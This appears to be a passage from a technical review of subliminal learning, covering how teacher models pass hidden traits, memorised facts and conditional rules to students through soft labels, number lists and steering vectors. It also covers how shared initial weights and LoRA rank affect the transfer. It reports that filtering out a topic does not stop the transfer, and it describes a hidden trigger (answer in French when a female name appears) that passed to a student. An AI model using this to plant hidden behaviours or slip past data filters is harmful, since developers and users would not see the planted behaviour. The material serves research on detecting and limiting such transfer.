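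The control parameters are the amount of data and the strength of the teacher's penalty. The order parameters are the size of each network's weights, the overlap of those weights with the line joining the two clouds, and the overlap between the two networks' weights. The replica method uses these to calculate the student's error on new points, and simulations with 4,000 inputs agreed with the calculation.

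The student inherits the effect of the teacher's penalty. A penalised teacher has small weights, so its probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, and a student can match them only if its own weights stay small too. With plenty of data, the penalty that was best for the teacher was also best for the student, although the student was not given its value. Applying a well-chosen penalty directly to the student worked as well as distillation. Distillation did better only with an optimal teacher, which penalised training cannot produce in this model. That teacher's student came close to the best possible error.

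The inheritance grows smoothly with the teacher's penalty. The student's error has sharp peaks as the amount of data varies, but they don't mark the onset of inheritance. Their location depends on the teacher's penalty. With a penalised teacher, the peak is at α = 0.5, where the number of examples equals the number of weights the student can train. If the teacher has almost no penalty, its outputs are nearly all 0 or 1, and the peak moves to the point where a line can no longer separate the student's labels.

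This is mild unintended transfer. The penalty does not affect the true labels, but it makes the teacher's soft outputs on the training points less confident. Rounding each output to the more likely class would remove most of this signal.

Later exact work on distillation mostly concerns whether students perform better. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports a phase transition in linear regression, but the transition is in the form of the best possible teacher, which changes from amplifying to shrinking. In the settings of *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026), the student reaches the same solution as it would with true labels, only more efficiently, so no trait from the teacher can last. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) uses order parameters to study the gap between imitating a teacher and doing the task well,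 and leaves fuller phase diagrams to future work.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) bears more directly on unwanted traits. It shows that in linear regression, if the teacher can represent everything the student can, the student cannot capture any part of the true function that the teacher cannot represent. The student therefore inherits all of the teacher's blind spots, with no threshold.

### Facts the student never saw

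*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) probably gives the closest solvable analogue of unintended transfer. The teacher memorises n random inputs, each with a random class. The classes follow no pattern, so a network can only guess the class of an input it has not seen. The student trains on the teacher's soft outputs for a fraction f of the inputs and is then tested on the rest.

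In a small example with two-dimensional inputs and 20 classes, students trained on 60 percent of the facts got about 66 percent of the remaining facts right, compared with about 6 percent for students trained on the classes alone.

For a linear classifier with two classes and d weights, simple formulas give the thresholds. The teacher can memorise at most 2d facts. Its raw score for an input, called the logit, is a weighted sum of the input's components, so every logit the student sees is one linear equation for the teacher's d weights. The student can solve for all of them once it has d equations, that is, when fn = d. In terms of the sample ratio α = n/d, the student recovers every missing fact when

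1/f ≤ α ≤ 2

For f = 0.8, recovery should be complete from α = 1.25. At that point, a teacher with 1,600 weights has memorised 2,000 facts, and a student that sees 1,600 of them can reconstruct the other 400. In experiments at this size, students passed 99 percent accuracy on the missing facts at about α = 1.26, and the teacher's memory failed at about 1.96. A student that sees fewer than half of the facts can never recover all the rest, because the teacher's memory fails before α is high enough for full recovery.

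Below the threshold, accuracy on the missing facts rises gradually from chance as α grows. Leakage becomes complete at the threshold, so a developer who waited for the threshold as a warning would be far too late. The threshold is the same kink at which the linear student in the earlier example finished acquiring its trait.

More classes make leakage easier. A teacher with c classes has dc weights, but each soft label supplies about c numbers, so the student still needs only about d examples to identify the teacher. The number of facts that the teacher can hold grows roughly as dc/log c. Behrens and Zdeborová found this scaling in experiments with up to 50 classes. A language model's vocabulary is far larger, so by this count soft distillation should leak a lot of information, but this extrapolates far beyond the tested range.

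### Temperature

Developers usually soften a teacher's probabilities with a temperature τ, dividing every logit by τ before converting it to a probability. Suppose the logits of two classes differ by 2 on one input and by 4 on another. At τ = 10, the favoured class gets probabilities of 0.55 and 0.60, which a student can easily tell apart. At τ = 0.1, both probabilities are within a hundred-millionth of 1, so the soft labels are effectively hard labels. At a very high temperature, the probabilities all approach equality and the information disappears again.

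With perfect precision, a student could recover the logits at any finite temperature above zero, so there is no critical temperature at which the information is lost. But temperature changes which solution training favours, and the measured data thresholds shift with temperature.

Behrens and Zdeborová saw this in small transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They stopped training some teachers after the models had memorised their 3,830 training sums but before they had learned the general rule. At a high temperature (τ = 10), students of these teachers could recover all the memorised sums that the students had not seen, but failed on other sums just as their teachers did. At τ = 0.1, the students no longer depended on their teacher and learned the rule themselves when given enough data.

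### A jump in nonlinear students

In a network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLU units, 1,000 inputs and 100 classes, the student's accuracy can change abruptly. When the teacher had memorised 25,000 facts, the student's accuracy on unseen facts rose steadily with the fraction it saw. When the teacher had memorised 100,000, students that saw a small fraction did worse than in the 25,000-fact case, and seeing a larger fraction at first lowered their accuracy even on the facts they trained on. Past a certain fraction, accuracy on both seen and unseen facts jumped to 100 percent.

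The same jump appears during training. A student that saw 65 percent of the 100,000 facts stayed at an intermediate accuracy for a while, then became perfect on both sets almost at once. Before the jump, it was about as accurate as a control student trained on soft labels that Behrens and Zdeborová had shuffled among inputs of the same class. They conclude that the network has two kinds of solution, one that memorises the soft labels and one that reproduces the teacher.

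This jump resembles specialisation in the planted-teacher theory, but there is no exact formula for where it occurs. A rough count suggests that it takes more data than necessary. A student that saw 65 percent of 50,000 facts received about 3.2 million independent numbers, nearly six times as many as the network has weights, but did not recover the teacher. As with the committee machines, the data may determine the teacher well before there is enough of it for Adam to find the teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová also varied the number of hidden units, and the accuracy curves nearly coincided when plotted against the number of examples per unit. They ran each setting only once and left wide gaps between data sizes, so their results cannot show whether the jump sharpens as the networks grow.

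Some of the information in soft labels is in very small probabilities. In a setting where students otherwise recovered the teacher, setting only the smallest of the 100 entries in every soft label to zero seriously impaired learning. Removing all examples of one class from the training set left accuracy on that class high, as long as the other examples' soft labels still included its probability. For the same reason, a filter here that deletes every example about a topic would not prevent students from learning it.

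A larger model showed leakage without the jump. Behrens and Zdeborová fine-tuned GPT-2 to memorise 6,000 number sequences, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Students that saw 20, 50 and 80 percent of the sequences correctly classified 21, 52 and 65 percent of the remaining sequences, respectively, where chance is 0.1 percent. None of the settings they tried gave perfect recovery.

All of these students received soft labels. A teacher that passed on only the correct class of each training fact would reveal nothing about the missing facts. Labels sampled from the teacher's probabilities keep some of the information but add noise. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues argue in *Sampled hard labels from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* that such noise causes a fundamental problem even in simple logistic regression. However, *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation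 for Language Models* reports that in real language models, hard distillation passed on 2.7 times as many teacher-specific memorised examples as soft distillation. One likely reason is that a language model can write out a memorised passage in full, which the random-label model rules out.

### A trait that is missing from the text

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) solves an approximate model of subliminal learning itself. The teacher is Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B with a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations to make it favour one animal. The teacher writes number lists. The student is the same model with a steering vector that starts at zero, and training changes only this vector. The order parameter is the cosine between the two vectors.

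If the vectors are small, the student follows nearly the same equation as the linear student near a shared start. The matrix JᵀJ gives way to the Fisher matrix F, which records how strongly each direction of the vector affects the model's predictions on number lists. Consider one direction in which the teacher's vector has component a and F has eigenvalue λ. After training on N sampled tokens has restored a share s of that component, the expected squared error is

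(1 − s)²a² + s²/(Nλ)

The first part is what the student has yet to learn, and it shrinks as training continues. The second is sampling noise, and it grows. Minimising the sum shows that the best achievable share is

s = Nλa²/(1 + Nλa²)

This curve has no threshold. Raising the share from a tenth to nine tenths takes 81 times as much data however large the model is, so the rise is no sharper in larger models. A component half as strong needs four times as much data to reach the same share, which is consistent with the earlier 1/ε² estimate.

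The experiments fit this picture fairly well. With soft distillation, which removes the sampling noise, a few hundred number lists were enough for almost perfect recovery. Students recovered the directions with large λ first. With hard distillation on 500 lists, the error was lowest after 100 updates and then rose, while with 8,000 lists it kept falling until update 880. New samples from a fixed pool of 500 prompts helped as much as new prompts did, so the data already identified the teacher, in the random-label model's terms, and the students needed more data mainly to average out noise.

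The equation assumes F stays fixed, and the teacher's vector has only 3,584 components. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the same account holds for system prompts, low-rank fine-tuning or full fine-tuning.

The table sorts the models by whether the trait is absent from what the student trains on.

| Model | Order parameter or outcome | Kind of change | Trait absent from the training outputs? |
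|---|---|---|---|
| Dhifallah and Lu | Best share of weights to copy | Jump in the best choice, smooth errors | No separate trait |
| Tahir and colleagues | Advantage over training from scratch | Smooth change of sign; kink at n = d | No separate trait |
| Ingrosso and colleagues | Source-target kernel, test error | Smooth | No separate trait |
| Saglietti and Zdeborová | Weight size and overlaps | Smooth in the teacher's penalty | Absent from true labels, visible in soft outputs |
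| Behrens and Zdeborová | Accuracy on unseen facts | Kink in linear students, jump in ReLU students | Absent from class labels, encoded in soft outputs |
| Chen and colleagues | Cosine between steering vectors | Smooth | Absent from the text, encoded in token frequencies |

Only in the last two models does the student acquire specific content that a reader would not find in the teacher's hard outputs. (Small digit classifiers that learn from noise also do this, as in Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), *Learning Through Noise*.) Of the two, the ReLU student jumps and Chen and colleagues' student does not, perhaps because of where they start. The ReLU student begins with random weights and has to learn the whole teacher, whereas Chen and colleagues' student already has everything except one small vector. If so, a jump is most plausible when developers distil soft outputs into an unrelated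 student, and least plausible in the owl experiment. No published work tests this comparison directly, and even the ReLU student learned some of the missing facts before it jumped.

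## Does fine-tuning stay near the starting point?

The argument that transfer is gradual assumes that the student stays close to its original weights, where its outputs change nearly linearly with the weights. If fine-tuning instead changes the model's features substantially, the plateaus and jumps predicted by the planted-teacher theory become more plausible. Researchers have tested the linear description on ordinary fine-tuning tasks, but the evidence on whether it applies to unintended transfer is mostly indirect.

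### Kernel tests on language models

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions for kernel behaviour. Each training step must change the output by about as much as the gradient predicts, and the gradient on every input must stay close to its value before training. Almost any run with small enough steps meets the first condition. The second is harder because it amounts to keeping the neural tangent kernel fixed.

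The usual kernel describes plain gradient descent, whereas developers mostly use Adam. Early in training, Adam moves every weight by roughly the same amount, and only the sign of the gradient matters. Malladi and colleagues proved that the kernel then becomes

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0) · sign(∇f(x′; θ0))

They tested kernels of this kind on 14 language tasks, using models pretrained to fill in missing words. The kernel did well only when a meaningful prompt turned the task into filling in a blank, for example by adding "It was ___" to a review and comparing the scores for "great" and "terrible". A fixed kernel could then often also describe the actual course of fine-tuning. The kernel did poorly when they added a new output layer to the model instead of using a prompt.

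Their explanation is that a good prompt makes the new task a special case of pretraining, so the model starts with a small error and small weight changes are enough. Continuing a list of numbers should qualify, since the student can already do it, though the student doesn't start extremely close to the target. In one test from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Qwen2.5-7B's loss on a cat-loving teacher's numbers was 0.727 per token without the cat prompt and about 0.586 with it. That gap of about 0.14 is similar to the gap between a fair coin and one that lands heads three times in four.

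Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, note that Malladi and colleagues' own results include fine-tuning runs that are not linear. They keep training near the start by adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖² to the loss. For squared error, they prove that after training time t

‖θ_t − θ0‖ ≤ 2L‖f(θ0) − y‖ · (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

where y is the target and L limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights. With the penalty, this bound levels off. Without it, the bound grows in proportion to t, so it gives no lasting guarantee. Their experiments with low-rank fine-tuning support the theory, although too strong a penalty can hurt performance. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) also adopts the linear approximation for pretrained language models, citing earlier experiments.

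The linear description therefore fits best when a prompt makes the task familiar, or when a penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values. The number-list experiments resemble the first case but usually have no such penalty. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* also found that the effect of a single training step changed as the student trained, which is some evidence against a fixed kernel in subliminal learning itself.

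### When the teacher moves too far

In Zhang and Chen's digit experiment, students first improved and then got worse as their teachers moved further from the shared starting point. The students were classical networks with 128 hidden units that learned from six auxiliary outputs on random noise.

Far from the starting weights, the Jacobian changes as the student trains, and many different weight changes can produce similar auxiliary outputs. The student may then match those outputs without learning the teacher's digit skills.

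A network with a single weight θ shows how this can happen. Suppose the output the student imitates is sin θ, the trait is θ itself, and the student starts at θ = 0. Gradient descent increases θ until sin θ matches the teacher's output, then stops. The student matches the output exactly in every case, but it ends at θ = 1 when the teacher is at 1, at 1.14 when the teacher is at 2, and at only 0.14 when the teacher is at 3.

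In this example, transfer peaks with a kink at θ = π/2 and then declines steadily. A real network has many directions, and they would probably reach their turning points at different distances, rounding off the kink. Zhang and Chen varied the teacher's learning rate at only one network size, so their results cannot show whether the decline sharpens in larger networks.

### What the training outputs reveal

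Transfer can also fail when the teacher stays close to its starting point, if the outputs that the student imitates do not depend on the weight changes behind the trait. Zhang and Chen tested this with networks that classified both handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, and measured the trait as the share of trouser and sandal pictures that a network assigned to the wrong one of the two classes. The student started with the weights the teacher had before this training, and learned to match only the teacher's digit scores on digit images.

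Let Δ be the teacher's weight change and J the Jacobian of the digit scores. In the linear approximation, the part of Δ that the student can recover is

Δ_pub = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹JΔ

where λ is now a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. If g is the gradient of the trouser–sandal confusion, the cross-task susceptibility is

χ = (g · Δ_pub)/(g · Δ)

This is the share of the trait's gain that remains after the restriction to digit scores. As λ goes to zero, Δ_pub approaches the projection PΔ from the example of the linear student with a thousand weights, where χ averaged n/d.

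Zhang and Chen compared χ with the transfer ratio, which is the student's rate of confusion divided by the teacher's. The quantum network in the table is a simulated quantum circuit with 540 adjustable parameters.

| Network | χ from 16 digit images | χ from all 5,000 images | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, 4 hidden units | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Quantum | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The main comparison used only 16 images and underestimated how much information the digit scores contain. When computed on all the students' training images, χ is very close to the measured transfer in both networks. This is encouraging for the linear theory, although the classical figures have standard errors of about 0.17. In two small convolutional networks, χ and transfer were both near zero.

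If χ is zero, the student's gradient never pushes it towards the trait, and longer training on the same inputs won't change that as long as J stays fixed. But if training changes J, a direction that had no effect on the digit scores at the start could begin to affect them later. The trait could then appear after a delay, which a calculation at the starting weights would not predict.

There is no sign that χ itself reaches zero abruptly. Transfer and χ were both low in the classical networks and declined as the hidden layer widened from 4 to 128 units. The formula also multiplies each direction with singular value s by s²/(s² + λ), which varies smoothly. Zhang and Chen describe a collapse of transfer at large teacher distances, but again did not test whether it sharpens with network size.

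### A single steering vector

When a language model learns an animal preference from its teacher, most of what it learns may be one steering vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* compares the teacher's vector with the student's in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The teacher's vector is the average change in internal activations from the trait prompt, and the student's is the average change from fine-tuning. Their cosine similarity rose steadily over the first thousand training steps. For students whose teacher had no prompt, it stayed around 0.1.

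Adding the student's vector to the original model produced the preference without fine-tuning. Cancelling the change along that vector in the trained student removed more than half of the preference. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented almost all of the transfer.

In a further test of 16 animals, the more strongly a vector could steer the original Qwen model towards an animal, the more often the trained student named it (correlation 0.75). Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn those preferences either. In a related experiment with steered teachers, students learned even random vectors, which had no recognisable effect on what they wrote. A student can therefore copy its teacher's internal shift without showing any visible trait.

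Peacocks were an exception. Steering worked well, but students showed no preference for peacocks after two epochs and a strong one after ten. The preference could have started late, or it could have grown slowly and been too weak at first to detect with the questions.

If fine-tuning mostly reuses the model's features, one would expect a constant shift along an existing direction, so such a shift makes the gradual account more plausible for animal preferences. It doesn't prove that account, because a student whose kernel changed substantially could end up with the same average shift. The constant-shift explanation also fails for digit classifiers, where training only the biases, which add constant vectors to the activations, left the student's accuracy near chance.

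### Rank and context

The same researchers found no subliminal learning in three language models when they trained all the weights, although students of steered teachers still learned a weaker version of the vector. Nief and colleagues also found no subliminal learning when they trained all the weights. In their experiments, cat preferences transferred best at rank 8, while owl, eagle and wolf preferences transferred best at higher ranks. For wolves, the result also depended heavily on the system prompt. The table shows how often their Qwen2.5-7B students mentioned wolves when the system prompt was the same in training and testing.

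| LoRA rank | "You are Qwen..." | "You are ChatGPT..." |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 61.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 97.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 36.0% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 17.9% |

Calling the transfer a LoRA artifact is probably too strong. Lower ranks need higher learning rates in this set-up, and students at low ranks do acquire preferences when the learning rate suits the rank. High ranks and full fine-tuning can also produce transfer, but they need far more data, up to hundreds of thousands of distinct examples for full fine-tuning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also found transfer with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent.

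The extra data requirement is roughly what the linear student would predict. Its share of the trait is n/d, so a student with more trainable weights d needs more examples n. Low-rank training is not quite linear, however. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank, α is a scaling constant, and training adjusts the small matrices A and B. Even if the model's output is linear in W, it is not linear in A and B, because they multiply each other. The four-weight student that illustrated grokking could leave the lazy regime because of similar products. A low-rank adapter could therefore learn new features of its own while the large model around it stays close to linear. Nief and colleagues found that below rank 64 the strongest single direction in BA was enough to produce most of the preference.

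Even a fixed kernel could produce the sharp, switch-like effect of the system prompt. Students trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in at most 1 percent of their answers when tested with the Qwen prompt. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues recovered most of the preference by switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. Switching it on everywhere else recovered very little of the preference.

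For a single weight matrix, the kernel between two texts is

K(x, x′) = Σ (δ_t · δ′_u)(a_t · a′_u)

where the sum runs over all pairs of positions t and u, a is the activation entering the matrix at a position, and δ is the gradient coming back to it. If a number prompt and an animal question begin with the same system prompt, their activations there are identical, because these models read from left to right. The shared words can therefore contribute a large part of the kernel. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and Nief and colleagues did not test it.

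### Skills that one vector cannot reproduce

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether subliminal learning can pass on more than a preference. They trained a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. They removed instructions and answers that mentioned counting or spelling, and trained a student on the remaining 11,000 answers. The original model counted correctly 27.3 percent of the time. The student reached 59.8 percent when both teacher and student used LoRA only in their attention layers, and 44.1 percent when both used it in all layers.

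For comparison, the researchers trained steering vectors directly on labelled counting examples, and the best reached 48.8 percent. They ran a similar comparison on a made-up task, predicting the four outputs of a small random neural network. Here the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text, and the score is R², the share of variation that the predictions explain.

| Task | Best steering vector | Subliminal student |
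|---|---|---|
| Letter counts from 0 to 10 | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counts from 11 to 15 | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Random network, whole-number inputs | R² = 0.39 | R² = 0.38 |
| Random network, inputs shifted by 0.5 | R² = 0.11 | R² = 0.29 |

The vector matched the student on the random network's usual inputs but did much worse on shifted ones. (With two other random networks, transfer was weaker, and the students did slightly worse than a simple linear fit.) These results show that one vector in one layer cannot explain everything students learn. They don't rule out steering more generally, because Dubiński and colleagues added their vector only at the last token of the prompt.

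They also don't show that the student left the linear regime. In the linear approximation, the output on input x changes by J(x)(θ − θ0), which can be different for each x, so a model can learn a complicated function of its inputs while remaining linear in its weights. The counting result is evidence against the single-vector explanation for this skill, but it provides little evidence about whether the kernel changed.

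The same paper reports that a student trained on number lists partly learned a hidden rule to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The student answered in French on 23.5 percent of such prompts with rank-8 LoRA in the attention layers only, 3.5 percent with rank-1 LoRA in all layers, and no more than 1 percent with rank-8 LoRA in all layers. Training fewer weights again increased transfer, as it did for animal preferences with limited data.

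### Noise in the weights

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights before creating the teacher and student. The noise was 10 percent of each weight matrix's standard deviation in Gemma 2B and 15 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, where they left the attention weights unchanged. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They take this as evidence that accidental connections in the weights carry the trait, since noise should weaken any connection that depends on meaning.

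The experiment added exactly the same noise to the teacher and the student, so their starting point changed but they still shared it. The result shows that the starting kernel affects transfer, which is consistent with the linear picture, but it does not show that the kernel stays fixed during training.

Hadley and Gultepe also disagree with the single-vector explanation. They found that students of steered teachers learned something very close to the teacher's vector, especially at the layer where the steering was applied, but students of prompted teachers did not. The choice of vector may explain part of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* measures the shift that the trait prompt causes. But that choice cannot explain why a new steering vector, which Hadley and Gultepe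 trained directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, failed to pass on the preference reliably.

Chen and colleagues studied only steered teachers. If prompted teachers cause a more complicated change, their students might not follow the smooth learning curve Chen and colleagues describe, even if the students stay in the linear regime.

### How to measure the regime

The evidence suggests that the student stays nearly linear when it learns simple preferences, at least when the teacher stays close to the starting point and the student trains few weights. It is much less clear whether this holds for skills and conditional behaviours. None of these experiments tracked the kernel while a language model acquired a trait from its teacher.

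The distance ‖θ_t − θ0‖ would not settle the question alone, because the same distance can leave one network's kernel almost unchanged and alter another's completely. A better measurement would take f to be the log-odds of naming an owl and calculate, at regular points during training,

E_t = |f(θ_t) − f(θ0) − J(θ_t − θ0)| / |f(θ_t) − f(θ0)|

This is the fraction of the trait's change that the linear approximation gets wrong. For LoRA, θ should stand for the full weight matrices, not for A and B. Researchers could compute J(θ_t − θ0) with one directional derivative per question, without storing the whole Jacobian. They should also track the kernel between number lists and animal questions, because errors caused by changes in the kernel can cancel in the total.

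The most direct test would be to train a linearised copy of the student on the same number lists. If the copy acquired the preference at the same rate as the real student, the transfer would not require new features. If only the real student acquired it, the case for a threshold would be much stronger. Repeating the comparison with teachers progressively further from the starting point would show how far from it the gradual account holds.

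## What must teacher and student have in common?

If transfer happened only between models with identical starting weights, that condition would itself be all-or-nothing, and developers could prevent transfer by distilling into a different base model, however much data they used. If transfer only weakens as the two models become less alike, a different base model lowers the risk without removing it, and more data might raise it again.

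### Evidence for a strict requirement

Early experiments suggested that transfer occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues' GPT-4.1 nano teacher shifted another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern for letter counting, where their best student on the teacher's own base model reached 59.8 percent. A student built on a different model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, scored 9.5 percent after training on a teacher's answers, compared with 9.3 percent for its control and 9.8 percent for the original model. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9 percent, so it was able to learn the task.

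The contrast was even starker in small digit classifiers. In the noise experiment of Li and colleagues, the student's accuracy was about 75 percent with a shared start but 9.5 percent, about chance level, when the teacher started from a different initial state. Without a shared start, the student's training steps barely pushed it towards the correct digits at any point in the run. Li and colleagues call a shared start a strict prerequisite because their kernel derivation needs both networks to have the same derivatives at the beginning.

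Hadley and Gultepe also conclude that the two models must start out very similar, but for a different reason. They argue that accidental connections in the weights carry the trait. If so, training on the numbers can strengthen the trait only in a student with the same connections.

### Which layers have to match

Brockers and colleagues tested the requirement one layer at a time. Like Li and colleagues, they used a digit classifier with a class head for the ten digit scores and an auxiliary head for m extra outputs. In their classifier, both heads sit on top of two hidden layers of 256 units. The teacher's auxiliary head and the student's class head stay fixed during training.

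Before training the student, they replaced some of its weights with new random ones and left the rest equal to the teacher's initial weights. Each result is an average over 20 random seeds.

| Part of the student with new weights | Effect on transfer |
|---|---|
| None | Accuracy rises with m and approaches the teacher's |
| First hidden layer, second, or both | Weaker, but returns when m is large enough |
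| Auxiliary head | Strongly suppressed |
| Class head | Chance accuracy at every m |

In the most favourable set-up, the student had entirely new hidden layers, 500 auxiliary outputs, a million noise images per epoch, and fixed heads that matched the teacher's. It recognised 96.82 percent of the digits, compared with 96.86 percent for its teacher. The student therefore does not need the same hidden weights as its teacher, at least in this small network.

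Linear algebra explains why the heads matter so much. Let f_T(x) and f_S(x) be the teacher's and student's features, meaning the outputs of the last hidden layer, and let A be the auxiliary head they share. Training pushes the student towards

A f_S(x) = A f_T(x)

With 500 random outputs and 256 features, this equation has only one solution, f_S(x) = f_T(x), so the student has to reproduce every one of the teacher's features, whatever hidden weights it uses. A matching class head then turns those features into the right digit scores.

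When there are fewer outputs than features, the student has to match only the part of the features that A preserves. A random projection from d dimensions to m keeps about m/d of the signal, which is 4 percent for 10 outputs and 20 percent for 50. This explains why students with new hidden layers need many auxiliary outputs.

A student trained to match the teacher on noise must also match it on digits, so the student's capacity matters. When Brockers and colleagues varied the width of the student's first hidden layer from 8 to 4,096 units, narrow students could not fit the teacher's outputs, and very wide ones fitted the training noise but did badly on new noise. Students with one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher still learned digits, and so did a convolutional network with about as many weights as its teacher.

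A student with new hidden layers resembles the planted student of the physics literature, but the shared head removes the symmetry that delays learning in a committee machine. Each unit in the last hidden layer has its own auxiliary weights, so swapping two units changes the outputs. This comparison is an inference from the two set-ups, and it would explain why a student can learn the features without first going through a symmetric plateau.

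A shared class head is the closest thing to a strict requirement. Brockers and colleagues prove that a student with an independently drawn class head averages exactly 10 percent accuracy on ten digits, even if its features are perfect, because a random head is equally likely to attach the digit labels in any order. But if the features separate the digits perfectly, a random relabelling still gets two or more of the ten digits right about a quarter of the time, so 20 percent accuracy in a single student would be weak evidence of transfer.

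A mismatched auxiliary head does less harm if the student's and teacher's hidden layers start from the same weights. The student's features then still resemble the teacher's, and training moves its auxiliary head back towards the teacher's. If the hidden layers and the auxiliary head are both new, the student learns a randomly rotated version of the features and transfer fails. According to the theory appendix, good accuracy requires both shared initial weights and a shared auxiliary head, but the student with new hidden layers is a counterexample, with 96.82 percent accuracy.

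### Reconciling the two digit experiments

Li and colleagues say only that the teacher in their ablation started from "a different initial state". If that state included new heads, the new class head alone would have reduced the student to chance, whatever happened in the hidden layers. The ablation would then show that some part of the starting weights has to match, but not which part.

If the ablation kept the heads the same, its result might instead reflect too few auxiliary outputs or too little noise. The network has 100 features and the ablation used 20 auxiliary outputs, so a student with a new hidden layer would receive only about a fifth of the signal. Both explanations are inferences, but repeating the ablation with the original heads, a new hidden layer and at least 100 auxiliary outputs would test them.

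The theoretical arguments don't conflict either. Li and colleagues show that the student's first small step is guaranteed to help if student and teacher share a starting point. Without a shared starting point, the first step may not help, but the student can still come to match the teacher's features after thousands of steps.

### More outputs or more noise

Brockers and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed with the number of auxiliary outputs and the number of noise images per epoch. In their standard set-up, teacher and student share all their initial weights. With a single auxiliary output, accuracy rose to about 83 percent as they added noise images, then declined. With only 1,000 noise images per epoch, accuracy levelled off at about 29 percent as they added outputs.

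The 83 percent result confirms that a student can learn most of the digits through a single auxiliary output if it sees enough noise. The later decline shows that extra noise cannot fully make up for a small head, and high accuracy required both a large head and a lot of noise. The map covers only one network size, so it cannot show whether any of its boundaries sharpen as networks grow.

### Small mismatches and large networks

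To test partial compatibility, Brockers and colleagues added Gaussian noise to one of the student's heads before training. Let r be the size of the noise divided by the typical size of the head's initial weights. For the auxiliary head, their theory says that the cosine between the student's and the teacher's weight changes falls by a factor of at least

√(1 + r²)

Noise a tenth as large as the weights reduces alignment by about 0.5 percent, noise half as large by 11 percent, and noise of equal size by 29 percent. When the ratio r of noise to weight size is small, the drop is close to r²/2, so halving r cuts the drop to a quarter. The formula describes the start of training and assumes small perturbations. It matched the first hidden layer well, but alignment in the second layer fell faster than the formula implies.

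Noise in the class head also reduces accuracy in proportion to r² when r is small. If the two unknown constants in the paper's approximate formula are both 1, a network with 97 percent accuracy loses about 0.3 percentage points at r = 0.5 and 1.3 points at r = 1. Actual losses could be quite different because the constants depend on the trained network.

Neither formula contains the number of features when written in terms of r. If the formulas hold, the decline should not get steeper in wider networks, so by the finite-size test the effect of a mismatch between heads is gradual rather than a sharp threshold.

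The student can fail to learn even when it and the teacher start from exactly the same weights. As Brockers and colleagues widened the last hidden layer towards 10,000 features, the teacher stayed accurate, but the student's accuracy first improved and then collapsed because random gradients had rotated the heads away from their initial directions. For N noise images and d features, the useful part of the auxiliary head's gradient grows like N and the random part like √(dN), so the ratio of useful to random grows like √(N/d). Doubling the number of features lowers this ratio by a factor of only 1.4, which again suggests a gradual change.

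Freezing the auxiliary head greatly slowed the drop, while freezing the class head alone did not prevent it. Some decline remained even with both heads frozen, so head drift is the main cause but not the only one.

### Language models with different histories

In a language model, one vocabulary layer produces the scores for every token. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the number tokens could act as the auxiliary head and the animal tokens as the class head. If so, traits might transfer between two models with similar vocabulary layers even if the rest of their weights differ.

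Tang, Anand and Paulo, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran the most systematic test of what teacher and student need to share. They used small Pythia and OLMo models without instruction training. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained students on 10,000 of those lists. They trained a control student on numbers from the teacher model before this fine-tuning.

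"Same initial weights" in their table refers to the random weights before pretraining. The one-step theorem concerns the weights at the start of distillation, which are identical only in the same-model rows. The second column gives the share of students whose preference exceeded every control's for the same pair of models. The other columns give those students' gains over their matched controls, in percentage points.

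| Relation between teacher and student | Share above every control | Median gain | 95th percentile | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86.1 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 8.0 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 | 61.1 |
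| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 30.2 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 8.1 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 12.2 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 7.6 | 18.9 |

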